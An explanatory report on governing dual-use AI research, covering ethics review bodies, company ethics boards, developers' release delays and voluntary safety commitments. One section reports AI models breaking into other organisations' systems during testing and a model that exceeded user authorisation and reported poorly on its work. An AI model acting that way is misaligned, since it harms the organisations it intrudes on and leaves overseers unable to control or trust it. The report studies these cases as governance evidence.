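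People who favour a one-sided pause in AI development argue that a leading company would send an unusually strong signal by giving up revenue and market share, and that competitors and governments might respond. Sceptics reply that a company can do this only once and will have less influence after it falls behind. The pauses in bird flu and DNA research give the first group some support, but they involved scientists who could speak to one another and agree to stop together. The leading AI companies are few enough to do the same, but the people who download open-weight models could not, because nobody has a list of them.

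## What can an ethics review stop, and who can overrule it?

One remedy for the unilateralist's curse is to let someone else decide and to accept their decision. Ethics review is the usual way to do this without a law. How well it works depends on whether people must request a review before they start work and on what happens when the reviewers object. Some committees can stop a project, but many can only advise the people who want to go ahead.

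### What triggers a review

In the United States, the most familiar reviewers are institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people. They grew out of the reaction to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, and researchers cannot start collecting data until their board agrees. But the boards protect a study's participants, not the wider public. Under federal rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, as Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) point out in *ESR*, an account of a newer kind of review at Stanford University. A board might therefore have to approve a survey of chemists about poisons, but would not have to approve a program that designs poisons.

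NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft biosafety policy from the US National Institutes of Health, names human-subjects review boards, animal-research committees and biosafety committees as the three pillars of oversight in biomedical research. A list of molecules in a file involves no person, animal or biohazard, so none of the three has an obvious reason to examine it.

In biology, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced earlier US dual-use rules on July 20, 2026. It bars federal money for experiments likely to make a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways and requires review of borderline proposals. The lead scientist must state in writing whether the work might qualify. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the institution weighs the risks and benefits, a single independent government-wide body makes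 a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. Those that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

These powers are strong, but they don't cover most of what is in dispute. The policy covers microorganisms, infectious material and toxins of biological origin, which excludes synthetic nerve agents. It also does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of a model to design new forms of biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on a government list of concern takes part. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the design in a laboratory. The 2024 policy recommended voluntary review of some computational models, according to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*. The new policy instead has the White House convene a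 group to monitor the field.

Funders can set wider conditions. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants to the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme filled in a checklist of ethical issues, and outside experts screened many of the proposals in line for funding. But *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that when large public funders ask about a project's impact, they focus on benefits to society, which gives applicants little reason to mention harms. Conferences can ask authors to discuss the harms their work might cause, and companies can set up their own ethics boards.

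| Form of review | What triggers it | What it can block | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-subjects committee | Research on people | Data collection | The committee |
| US review of dual-use biology | A federally funded plan that might make a biological agent more dangerous | Federal money | The funding agency |
| Stanford's review | A grant proposal to a participating fund | Release of the grant | The fund |
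| Conference ethics review | A submitted paper | Acceptance at that conference | The conference's organisers |
| Company ethics board | Whatever the company agrees to send it | Usually nothing | The company |

None of the reviews in this table would have stopped the MegaSyn run. It involved no human subjects or biological agents, the company had no ethics board, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a funder had to approve it. The journal reviewed the work only once there was a text to publish.

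### What Stanford's reviewers changed

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review closes part of this gap by withholding grant money until the review is complete. Researchers who want a grant from the university's AI institute must also submit a statement of the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. After the institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund, at least two academics from different fields read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the most worrying cases and can ask the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once.

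In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response on all six large grants and on ten of the 35 smaller ones, then supported all 41. For 26 of the 35 smaller projects, reviewers raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. Dual use was among the most common topics, appearing in ten of the researchers' statements and in the panel's comments on eight projects.

It is harder to tell whether the review changed the research. Of the 23 lead researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design. In interviews, only four of 16 could name a specific change, although one had rebuilt the whole project around privacy. Six more were at an early stage and expected the review to shape their later work. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they had not measured attitudes beforehand, and that a few people had applied because they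 liked the idea of the review.

One case study shows how little a review may require. A team planned to build AI models that interpret remote-sensing data for sustainability work. The team acknowledged that authoritarian governments might use such models for mass surveillance, but argued that those governments already had the data to build their own. It also promised to limit its own work to sustainability, which did not address the concern about how others might use the models. The panel objected that naming a possible misuse does not prevent it, and suggested further steps. It then let the project through without requiring a reply.

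By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, and deliberate misuse had come up as a risk in 61% of the AI institute's projects, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a submission from the institute and the review's organisers to the US National Science Foundation. One of these projects, a later proposal that closely resembled the MegaSyn case, was to build an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. Examples on the application form led the researchers to realise that someone could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel urged them to go further. The researchers consulted federal officials, companies and other scientists, decided existing guidance was inadequate, and went back to the panel for help. The panel then began work on a framework for handling misuse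 of AI in biomedicine.

Before receiving its grant, the Stanford team had to consider the question that Ekins and Urbina had missed, because a form required it. The review was much better at finding the problem than at solving it. Its power was also limited, because the fund made the final decision and rejected researchers could look for money elsewhere.

### What happens after a conference objects

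NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, required every paper submitted in 2020 to include a statement of its broader impact. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) examined 300 of these statements, including how specific and how certain authors were about the consequences they described. It notes that the conference gave authors little official guidance on what to write and published little about papers it rejected on ethical grounds. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) covered all 1,898 statements and compared them by subject, country and type of institution. Such studies can show what researchers were willing to write, but not whether writing it changed their work.

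Better evidence on what authors do next comes from ICLR, another leading conference, which publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) searched 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 that a reviewer had flagged for an ethical concern. The number flagged each year rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were withdrawn or rejected. The researchers traced 446 that later appeared elsewhere and compared the old and new versions by hand.

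| What authors changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| The methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. One author told the researchers that reviews were "mostly to filter out papers". That remark comes from one of three interviews, so it deserves less weight than the counts. The counts exclude projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and some flags were presumably mistaken. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and a different panel might not have raised it.

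The unilateralist's curse applies to conferences as well as developers. If each conference independently has a 50% chance of noticing a particular problem, an author who tries three has an 87.5% chance of finding at least one that misses it. Nishi and colleagues want authors to confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. They also want an ethics check before the full paper, while researchers can still change how they collect data. The first proposal would help only if several conferences adopted it, and neither would stop anyone from posting the work online.

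### Two boards that could only advise

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on AI. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) presented the council as an addition to the company's internal checks. Time reported that within a week one person had turned down the invitation and Google staff were campaigning to remove another, Kay Coles James, who led a conservative think tank. Their petition gained almost 2,500 signatures. The Register (2019) reported that Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher on the council, had not known who the other members would be. Google closed the council nine days after announcing it.

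Google picked the council's members and dissolved it after nine days. Only Google's employees, who had no formal role in the matter, made the company change course. The case is more informative about who held power than about the quality of outside advice, which is hard to judge from so short a period.

Axon, which makes Tasers for police forces, had a much more serious board. Its 11 members received $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended. They met formally twice a year, had outside staff to do research for them and published reports. In June 2022, after three years, Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine members resigned. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, count both boards as failures. Many of Google's staff would not accept the members it chose, whereas Axon chose people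 who took the job seriously but left them out of the decision that mattered most.

The members of Axon's ethics board had expertise and could speak publicly, but they had no right to see a plan before the company announced it and no power to delay it. Resigning drew attention to their objection, and bad publicity can change a company's decision when advice has not. But members can resign only once, and afterwards the company has fewer internal critics. Axon's next council gives feedback on a limited number of products.

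### What a review needs in order to stop something

Schuett and colleagues found only one company ethics board whose decisions were binding, Meta's Oversight Board. It can overrule the company about what stays up on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays its budget of $20 million a year into a trust several years ahead, so that the company cannot easily threaten to cut the board's funding. But the board has no say over which AI models Meta trains or releases.

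An ethics board can normally bind a company only if it sits outside the company and has a contract that obliges the company to follow its decisions. Even then, the contract may let the company's directors override the board, and a company that simply ignores it risks only a claim for breach of contract. An internal board is weaker on paper, since management can disband it and its members may fear for their jobs, but it learns much more about what the company is doing. Outside boards depend on what the company tells them, and the company can leave things out or bury them in long documents. An internal committee at DeepMind played a key part in deciding how to release AlphaFold, the company's program for predicting protein structures.

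A review's timing, as well as its power, affects what it can stop. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes reviewing certain biological models before training. Developers would need a review if they expected the model to have a dangerous capability, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, or planned to train it on sensitive pathogen data. Many of these models have a single declared purpose, so reviewers could judge much of the risk from the plan. They could ask for changes that are impossible later, such as leaving out some of the data, and as a last resort they could advise against building the model. The paper cites a survey of more than 1,100 biological models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse.

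This would have helped less with MegaSyn, where the dangerous step was a small change to an existing program. Reviewers of the original plan might have asked what would happen if someone reversed the scoring, as the Stanford applicants in effect did. But unless they also required the company to consult them again before trying it, their review would have ended long before the run. Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, describe AI agents that now carry out research tasks with partial autonomy, and warn of harmful research for which nobody is clearly accountable. A committee that only reviews a project at the start cannot assess experiments that an agent generates later.

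For medical research, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, recommend reviewing studies afterwards as well as in advance, because some researchers have come to treat advance approval as a formality. With dangerous model outputs, a later review could catch people who broke their promises and improve the next review, but it could not remove outputs that already exist.

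Most reviews also rely on researchers to report problems. A scientist who expects a report to delay the work or reduce its funding has a reason not to make one, and reviewers inside a company may put its commercial interests first. The new US policy on biology addresses this more firmly than the voluntary schemes do. Each year, its independent body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that their work raised no concern, and it must publish a report on its recommendations. For AI models, the proposal for review before training suggests two independent reviewers for each case and an anonymous register of past decisions, so that others can check whether similar projects were treated alike.

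Good reviewers are hard to find because they need to understand AI, biology or chemistry, and how attackers think, and few people know all three. Some of the relevant intelligence is also classified. Stanford's panel included philosophers, historians and doctors, who were well suited to questions of privacy and bias but might not have been able to tell which of 40,000 molecules were dangerous. A weak review can also do harm. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may check less carefully if they think an ethics board is handling the problem.

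### Giving reviewers a veto

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that ethics review fails mainly because reviewers cannot block research. They propose that universities, funders and professional bodies write a veto into their contracts and grants, which would not require a new treaty. A committee could use the veto only for reasons set out in advance, such as credible evidence that a military would adopt the work, that it would be used to monitor marginalised groups, or that it would break international law. Researchers could appeal, and the rules would forbid retaliation against people who raised objections.

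A small mathematical model supports the argument. Responsibility for a piece of research passes along a chain of n people and institutions, each with an equal share, and α is the chance that each additional one coordinates with the rest. The fraction of responsibility that anybody can enforce is

ρ = α^(n − 1) / n

With six links and α at 0.95, this comes to about 13%. In a second part of the model, each institution chooses a level of restraint from 0 to 1. Restraint brings some prestige, but it is costly, and an institution that shows it loses military funding to less careful competitors. With the paper's standard values, all institutions settle at 0.15.

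The model assumes that a veto raises the enforceable share to 100% and restraint to whatever level the veto sets. The calculation reasonably describes how responsibility gets lost in a long chain, but it gives no evidence that a real committee would use its veto well or that the institution would obey it. Sahoo and colleagues themselves expect inertia and attempts at capture.

The veto would also apply only to handing over or deploying research, not to inquiry or publication, so in the MegaSyn case it would not have stopped the run or the published comment. It might have covered the requests for the list, including the one from the White House, which Ekins had to answer on his own. That would have been an improvement, but a company that size would have needed an outside body to hold the veto, and it had no reason to create one.

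It is also hard to decide who should sit on such a committee. Sahoo and colleagues want the communities most exposed to harm to have votes equal to the experts'. This makes sense for surveillance, because people who live under it know things that engineers do not. It is harder to arrange for toxic chemistry or pathogens, because explaining the danger to a wide group may spread dangerous knowledge.

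### What review and professional codes can still do

A review without a veto can still be worth having. Almost none of the Stanford interviewees had been through a structured ethics review outside the programme, and most said it made them think harder about the consequences of their work. One psychologist had not known that the AI part of a joint project raised ethical questions until having to complete the statement led to a conversation with a colleague. Every researcher surveyed was willing to go through the process again, but 37% of those whom the panel had not asked for changes would do so only if required. A voluntary review would probably lose many of these researchers, who may include some of those who need it most.

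Reviewers can also adapt faster than lawmakers, since a university panel can start asking about a new kind of misuse at its next meeting. Stanford's organisers rewrote their instructions after noticing that researchers were playing down risks instead of planning for them. A presidential order of May 2025 called for a new US policy on dangerous biology, but the policy appeared 14 months later, and institutions then had another six months to set up their committees.

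Professional codes apply to people whose work no committee reviews. In 2015 a group of chemists from more than 20 countries drew up The Hague Ethical Guidelines, with support from the body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the guidelines, chemists should prevent the misuse of their science, teach others about the danger and hold one another accountable. In September 2022 the World Health Organization issued a framework for the life sciences that, according to *Public health round-up*, calls on leaders and others to govern dual-use research safely.

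Neither document binds anyone by itself. The Hague guidelines are principles from which a professional society or employer can write its own code, and the force of that code depends on how the society or employer penalizes people who break it. When Urbina and Ekins ran their program six years after the guidelines appeared, they still found no guidance on machine learning in chemistry. A doctor can lose the licence to practise for a serious breach of professional ethics. Computing has dozens of sets of ethical principles, as Bernstein and colleagues note, but no comparable way to enforce them, and a programmer needs no licence to run a molecule generator.

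## When have AI developers held back a model or a result, and for how long?

Company ethics boards can usually only advise, so the company that trains an AI model usually decides when to release it. A few companies have chosen to delay a release. Three of these delays have a clear beginning and end, and they lasted between four and nine months. In all three cases, someone else had a comparable system before the delay ended.

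### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. The company worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In August, before OpenAI released the full model, two graduate students at Brown University put online a full-sized copy they had trained themselves.

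Nine months with little misuse could mean the caution worked, or that there was never much danger. The students' copy makes the second explanation more likely, because anyone could have used it for more than two months before OpenAI released the original. In *Claude Mythos*, a review of a much later model, the commentator Zvi calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but thinks the worry was reasonable, since OpenAI did not yet know what it had built.

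Dario Amodei, who led the research team behind GPT-2, went on to co-found Anthropic and faced a similar choice there. In the summer of 2022, the company finished training its first Claude chatbot. Amodei decided not to release it, partly because he feared setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the race began anyway. Anthropic started selling access to Claude in March 2023. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

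Anthropic waited more than half a year, but the public got only the three months that OpenAI needed to launch something similar.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic finished a far more capable model, Mythos, in early 2026. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei later said that the company had held it back for safety for four months, from February to June. Outsiders could follow only the second half of the delay, which began on April 7, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make that model generally available.

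Anthropic gave computer security as its reason, writing in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. It promised them up to $100 million in free use.

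This danger was more specific than the one OpenAI had imagined in 2019, and outsiders could check some of it. Zvi admitted he was taking Anthropic's word, but reasoned that a false claim would soon have backfired because so many large security companies were trying the model. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, on the day of the announcement, that the restriction sounded necessary.

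Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a public version called Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that it has the same underlying model as the restricted version, Mythos 5, but automatically checks users' requests. Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. Anthropic had said in April that wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards, and in June it decided it had done so. Outside testers had tried to break the safeguards first, but Anthropic itself decided whether they were good enough.

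The US government disagreed within days. Officials feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards, and they banned foreign nationals from using either model. The ban would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so on June 12 (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026) the company suspended access for everybody. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with officials, who also worried about unauthorised access from China. The government relaxed the controls at the end of the month.

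Those weeks offline do not count as self-restraint. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. It is hard to say who was right about the danger, because both models came back on much the same terms as before, with a promise to let the government test future ones early. But the dispute shows the limits of a delay that a company ends on its own judgement. The most safety-minded of the large developers thought its safeguards were sufficient, and people with access to other information disagreed.

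Anthropic has kept the less guarded version restricted for much longer. In September, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October, the company opened it to more security professionals through a programme with three levels of access. However, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on a personal blog.

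Competitors caught up quickly but also adopted some of the same caution. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had comparable attack skills, in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* reported that April that OpenAI also planned to offer a separate security product to only a small group of partners. By June, OpenAI was giving unrestricted access to its best hacking models only to vetted researchers, companies and government bodies. It has also restricted GPT-Rosalind, its biology model. Anthropic's example may have influenced OpenAI, or both companies may have drawn the same conclusion from similar test results.

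### Models that overstepped their instructions

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had broken into another organisation's systems during testing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found three such break-ins. It then paused part of its training, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

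On September 28 OpenAI announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for reporting back on its work. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reports Jain's explanation that a model that persists through obstacles is more useful but also more likely to do something nobody permitted. Astra was more persistent than earlier models and worse at keeping to its limits. By mid-November Epoch AI was testing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which is now one of the strongest models on the market, so customers waited less than two months for a replacement.

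Google followed two days after OpenAI, withholding Gemini 4 Argon from the public "for now" and giving it only to a limited group, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Another model in the family, Gemini 4 Carbon, was also open only to selected users in late October, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it first overall. Google released a third, Gemini 4 Neon, on November 18.

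OpenAI held back Astra for a quite different reason than Anthropic held back Mythos. When a company withholds a model because criminals could misuse it, much of the benefit disappears once a rival sells something equivalent. Withholding a model because it exceeds its instructions protects the company's customers whatever the rival does. It also protects the company, since few businesses want an assistant that ignores limits and reports poorly on its own work. Restraint over unreliable behaviour should therefore survive competition better than restraint over misuse, but this self-interest also makes it weaker evidence that a company would give up money for the safety of strangers.

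### What Anthropic delayed in November

On November 30 Anthropic announced several delays at once, and some news reports conflated them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the six-week delay applied to the release of a finished model. However, the passages Johnson quotes from Amodei's essay describe the delays to release and to internal use separately and do not mention six weeks.

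The six weeks apply to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if safety and security had not improved enough by then. He wanted the time to protect the company's models against theft and make their behaviour more reliable. No incident had prompted the decision. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that smaller research projects continued.

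Anthropic had also paused the general release of some new models it had already built, because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, did not yet meet the standard it wanted for models that capable. In that passage Amodei does not name the models or give a release date.

Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of a new model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This is unusual, because developers normally keep using a model that they withhold from the public. Anthropic, for example, had been finding software flaws with Mythos for weeks before announcing it. Limits on staff use address the risk that a model might act without permission inside the company, which most of the other delays did not address.

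| When | What the developer held back | Stated reason | Who still had access | Length and ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Full version of GPT-2 | Fake news and spam | OpenAI | Nine months, then full release |
| Summer 2022 | First Claude | Fear of starting a race | Anthropic | Until March 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared |
| February 2026 | Claude Mythos | Cyberattacks | Anthropic, and from April about 50 organisations | Four months, then a public version with safeguards |
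| September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeded its instructions and reported poorly on its work | Not the public | A successor followed within two months |
| September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Safety concerns | A limited group | "For now" |
| November 2026 | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Theft and unreliable behaviour | Nobody, since the model did not exist | At least six weeks |
| November 2026 | General release of some new Anthropic models | Weak misuse classifiers | Not general customers | Until the classifiers improve |

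Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will put off the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which builds forecasting models of AI progress. His estimate is a median from one such model, and he thinks it is slightly too low. The figure is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company loses little progress toward its next model.

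Both can be right, because Amodei was measuring how much the delay hurts Anthropic and Lifland how much it helps everyone else. A company that releases a model six weeks late may lose customers to a rival even though dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. Lifland saw more promise in a smaller item in the announcement, which was that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on making future models more capable. He projects that if Anthropic kept this up while AI took over more of the research, full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks.

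The public may gain more from what Anthropic does during the six-week delay than from the delay itself. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. If this work makes its models harder to steal, the benefit will last beyond January.

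### Holding back a single result

A developer can also restrict a model while publishing what it finds, or do the reverse. Mythos found thousands of flaws in other people's software, and publishing them all at once would have been as dangerous as releasing the model. Anthropic reported flaws to the software's maintainers and publicly described some of them after the maintainers had fixed them. One was a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security.

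For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the string, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company had it in April. Such checks are rarely possible when a company says it has held something back.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a different kind of finding. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. The trade site PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's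 designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's announcement.

Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, so publishing the attack put no users at risk, while withholding it could have let a weak design become a standard. Millions of people were already using the programs with the software flaws, and secrecy protected them until a repair was ready. In both cases, somebody could remove the danger by abandoning the design or fixing the program. No comparable fix exists for the 40,000 molecules that Ekins and Urbina generated, so publishing the list would help an attacker more than a defender, and the reason to keep it secret does not expire.

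The usual practice in computer security is therefore a poor guide for toxic chemistry. It requires a maintainer to notify and a fix that can reach users. It has worked well for AI developers largely because the most dangerous results they have announced so far were in software.

### Is restraint a form of marketing?

A developer that calls its product too dangerous to sell also implies that the product is powerful. Big Technology asked in April whether "most dangerous" had come to mean "most powerful", and whether the warnings were hiding a shortage of the computers needed to serve Mythos to everyone. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused an Anthropic co-founder of spreading fear to shape regulation in the company's favour. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the accusation a convenient line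 for Anthropic's opponents and concluded that the company's leaders were not faking their worries.

The computer-shortage theory has some support. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models, and the company planned to include it in ordinary subscriptions for only about two weeks. But a company short of computers can charge more instead of restricting access, and a shortage does not explain why Anthropic gave Mythos first to people who repair software, or why Fable passes questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model. *Behold Mythos!*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, acknowledges that some observers suspected a market signal but considers it reasonable to offer separate restricted and guarded versions while security teams catch up.

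Tech Trenches makes a more detailed case about the November announcement. Anthropic had listed its shares on November 19, eleven days before the announcement. It had already told investors in an October 26 filing that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, then presented the same delay to the public as news. New versions of Fable and Mythos had come out on November 9, ten days before the listing. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also notes that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months.

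Despite the delay, the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence that the delay worked as marketing, because an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close that day, which forces some funds to buy. The Tech Trenches post acknowledges this, and also accepts that the company really did delay something, since a false statement in a filing to investors carries legal risk.

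The earlier cases give better evidence that developers lost something by holding back. Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI did release a comparable model while Mythos was still restricted, which supports his claim. The 2022 decision is the hardest to explain as marketing, since Anthropic gave up the chance to launch first and OpenAI became famous instead. But the figure of billions was calculated in hindsight. Amodei could not have known in the summer of 2022 that a chatbot would set off an investment boom, so the case does not show that he would knowingly have given up that much.

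In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he expects careful companies to attract better staff, which pushes competitors to copy them. He calls this a "race to the top" and tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know why they chose Anthropic. If he is right, good publicity helps restraint spread, and a decision to hold back can be both sincere and advertised. But a company gets this benefit only from restraint that people notice and admire. It has less reason to hold back where nobody is watching, or where customers would rather have the product.

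### The decisions nobody announces

A company that worries about a model and releases it anyway has no reason to announce it, so the public record consists almost entirely of cases where a developer held back. It cannot show how often employees asked for a delay and were overruled, or how often nobody raised the question. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the seven delays in the table are most of the serious cases developers faced or a small fraction of them.

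Even when something has gone wrong, developers can take months to disclose it. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' computers in May 2026 during a test of its hacking skills. Google disclosed this in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. A company that can keep quiet about such intrusions for four months could more easily keep quiet about an internal debate over whether to release a model.

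The companies are also the main source for how long the delays lasted. Outsiders could see when Anthropic released Fable, but they have only Amodei's word that Mythos could have come out in February. The Tech Trenches writer points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining. Anthropic will also decide for itself when its security is good enough to begin pretraining. It has started letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and they could in principle check such dates.

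The record also comes almost entirely from three large companies that have reputations to protect and reporters following them. The public knows about the MegaSyn run because the scientists published it. Another small firm could have made the same change to similar software and kept sorting the results without telling anyone.

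## Do developers keep written promises when competition makes them costly?

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have made written promises about how they will treat future models. Such a promise is a voluntary commitment if breaking it carries no legal penalty of its own. Outsiders can compare it with what the company later does. The promise that would hurt a company's business most is to stop training or releasing models until its safeguards are good enough. By mid-2026, four of the leading developers had weakened or dropped that promise.

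### How a safety framework works

Most of these promises are now in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A framework needs a capability threshold, a test, a required safeguard and somebody who decides.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set one threshold at the ability to significantly help a person with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic first checked whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested, and if so, ran more thorough tests. Unless these showed that the model was well below the threshold, the company would treat the model as having crossed it.

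Crossing the threshold triggered a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic had to show that its protections could withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and that the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy, were strongly protected against theft by non-state attackers. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, made the final decision.

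Anthropic switched on these safeguards in May 2025. The tests proved harder to get right, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledged when it rewrote the policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards when it was unsure. A company under more commercial pressure could decide not to apply them under the same uncertainty, and outsiders would have little basis for objecting.

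### What the scoring studies found

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

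The sixteen companies averaged 53.3%, ranging from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. They did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but 17% fits the individual scores.) The next lowest average, 34.4%, was for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, or that they had tested their models for every kind of risk on the White House's list. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models.

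A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any, so the scores do not show that companies broke about half their promises. A company may have excellent security and good reasons to keep quiet about it. Scores can also be misleadingly high. The average for marking AI-made sound and images was 92%, partly because half the companies make neither and passed automatically. Cost explains only some of the pattern. Protecting model weights is expensive, but a scheme that rewards people for reporting flaws is fairly cheap, and half the companies showed no sign of one. Nobody knows how much of this work the companies would have done without the commitments.

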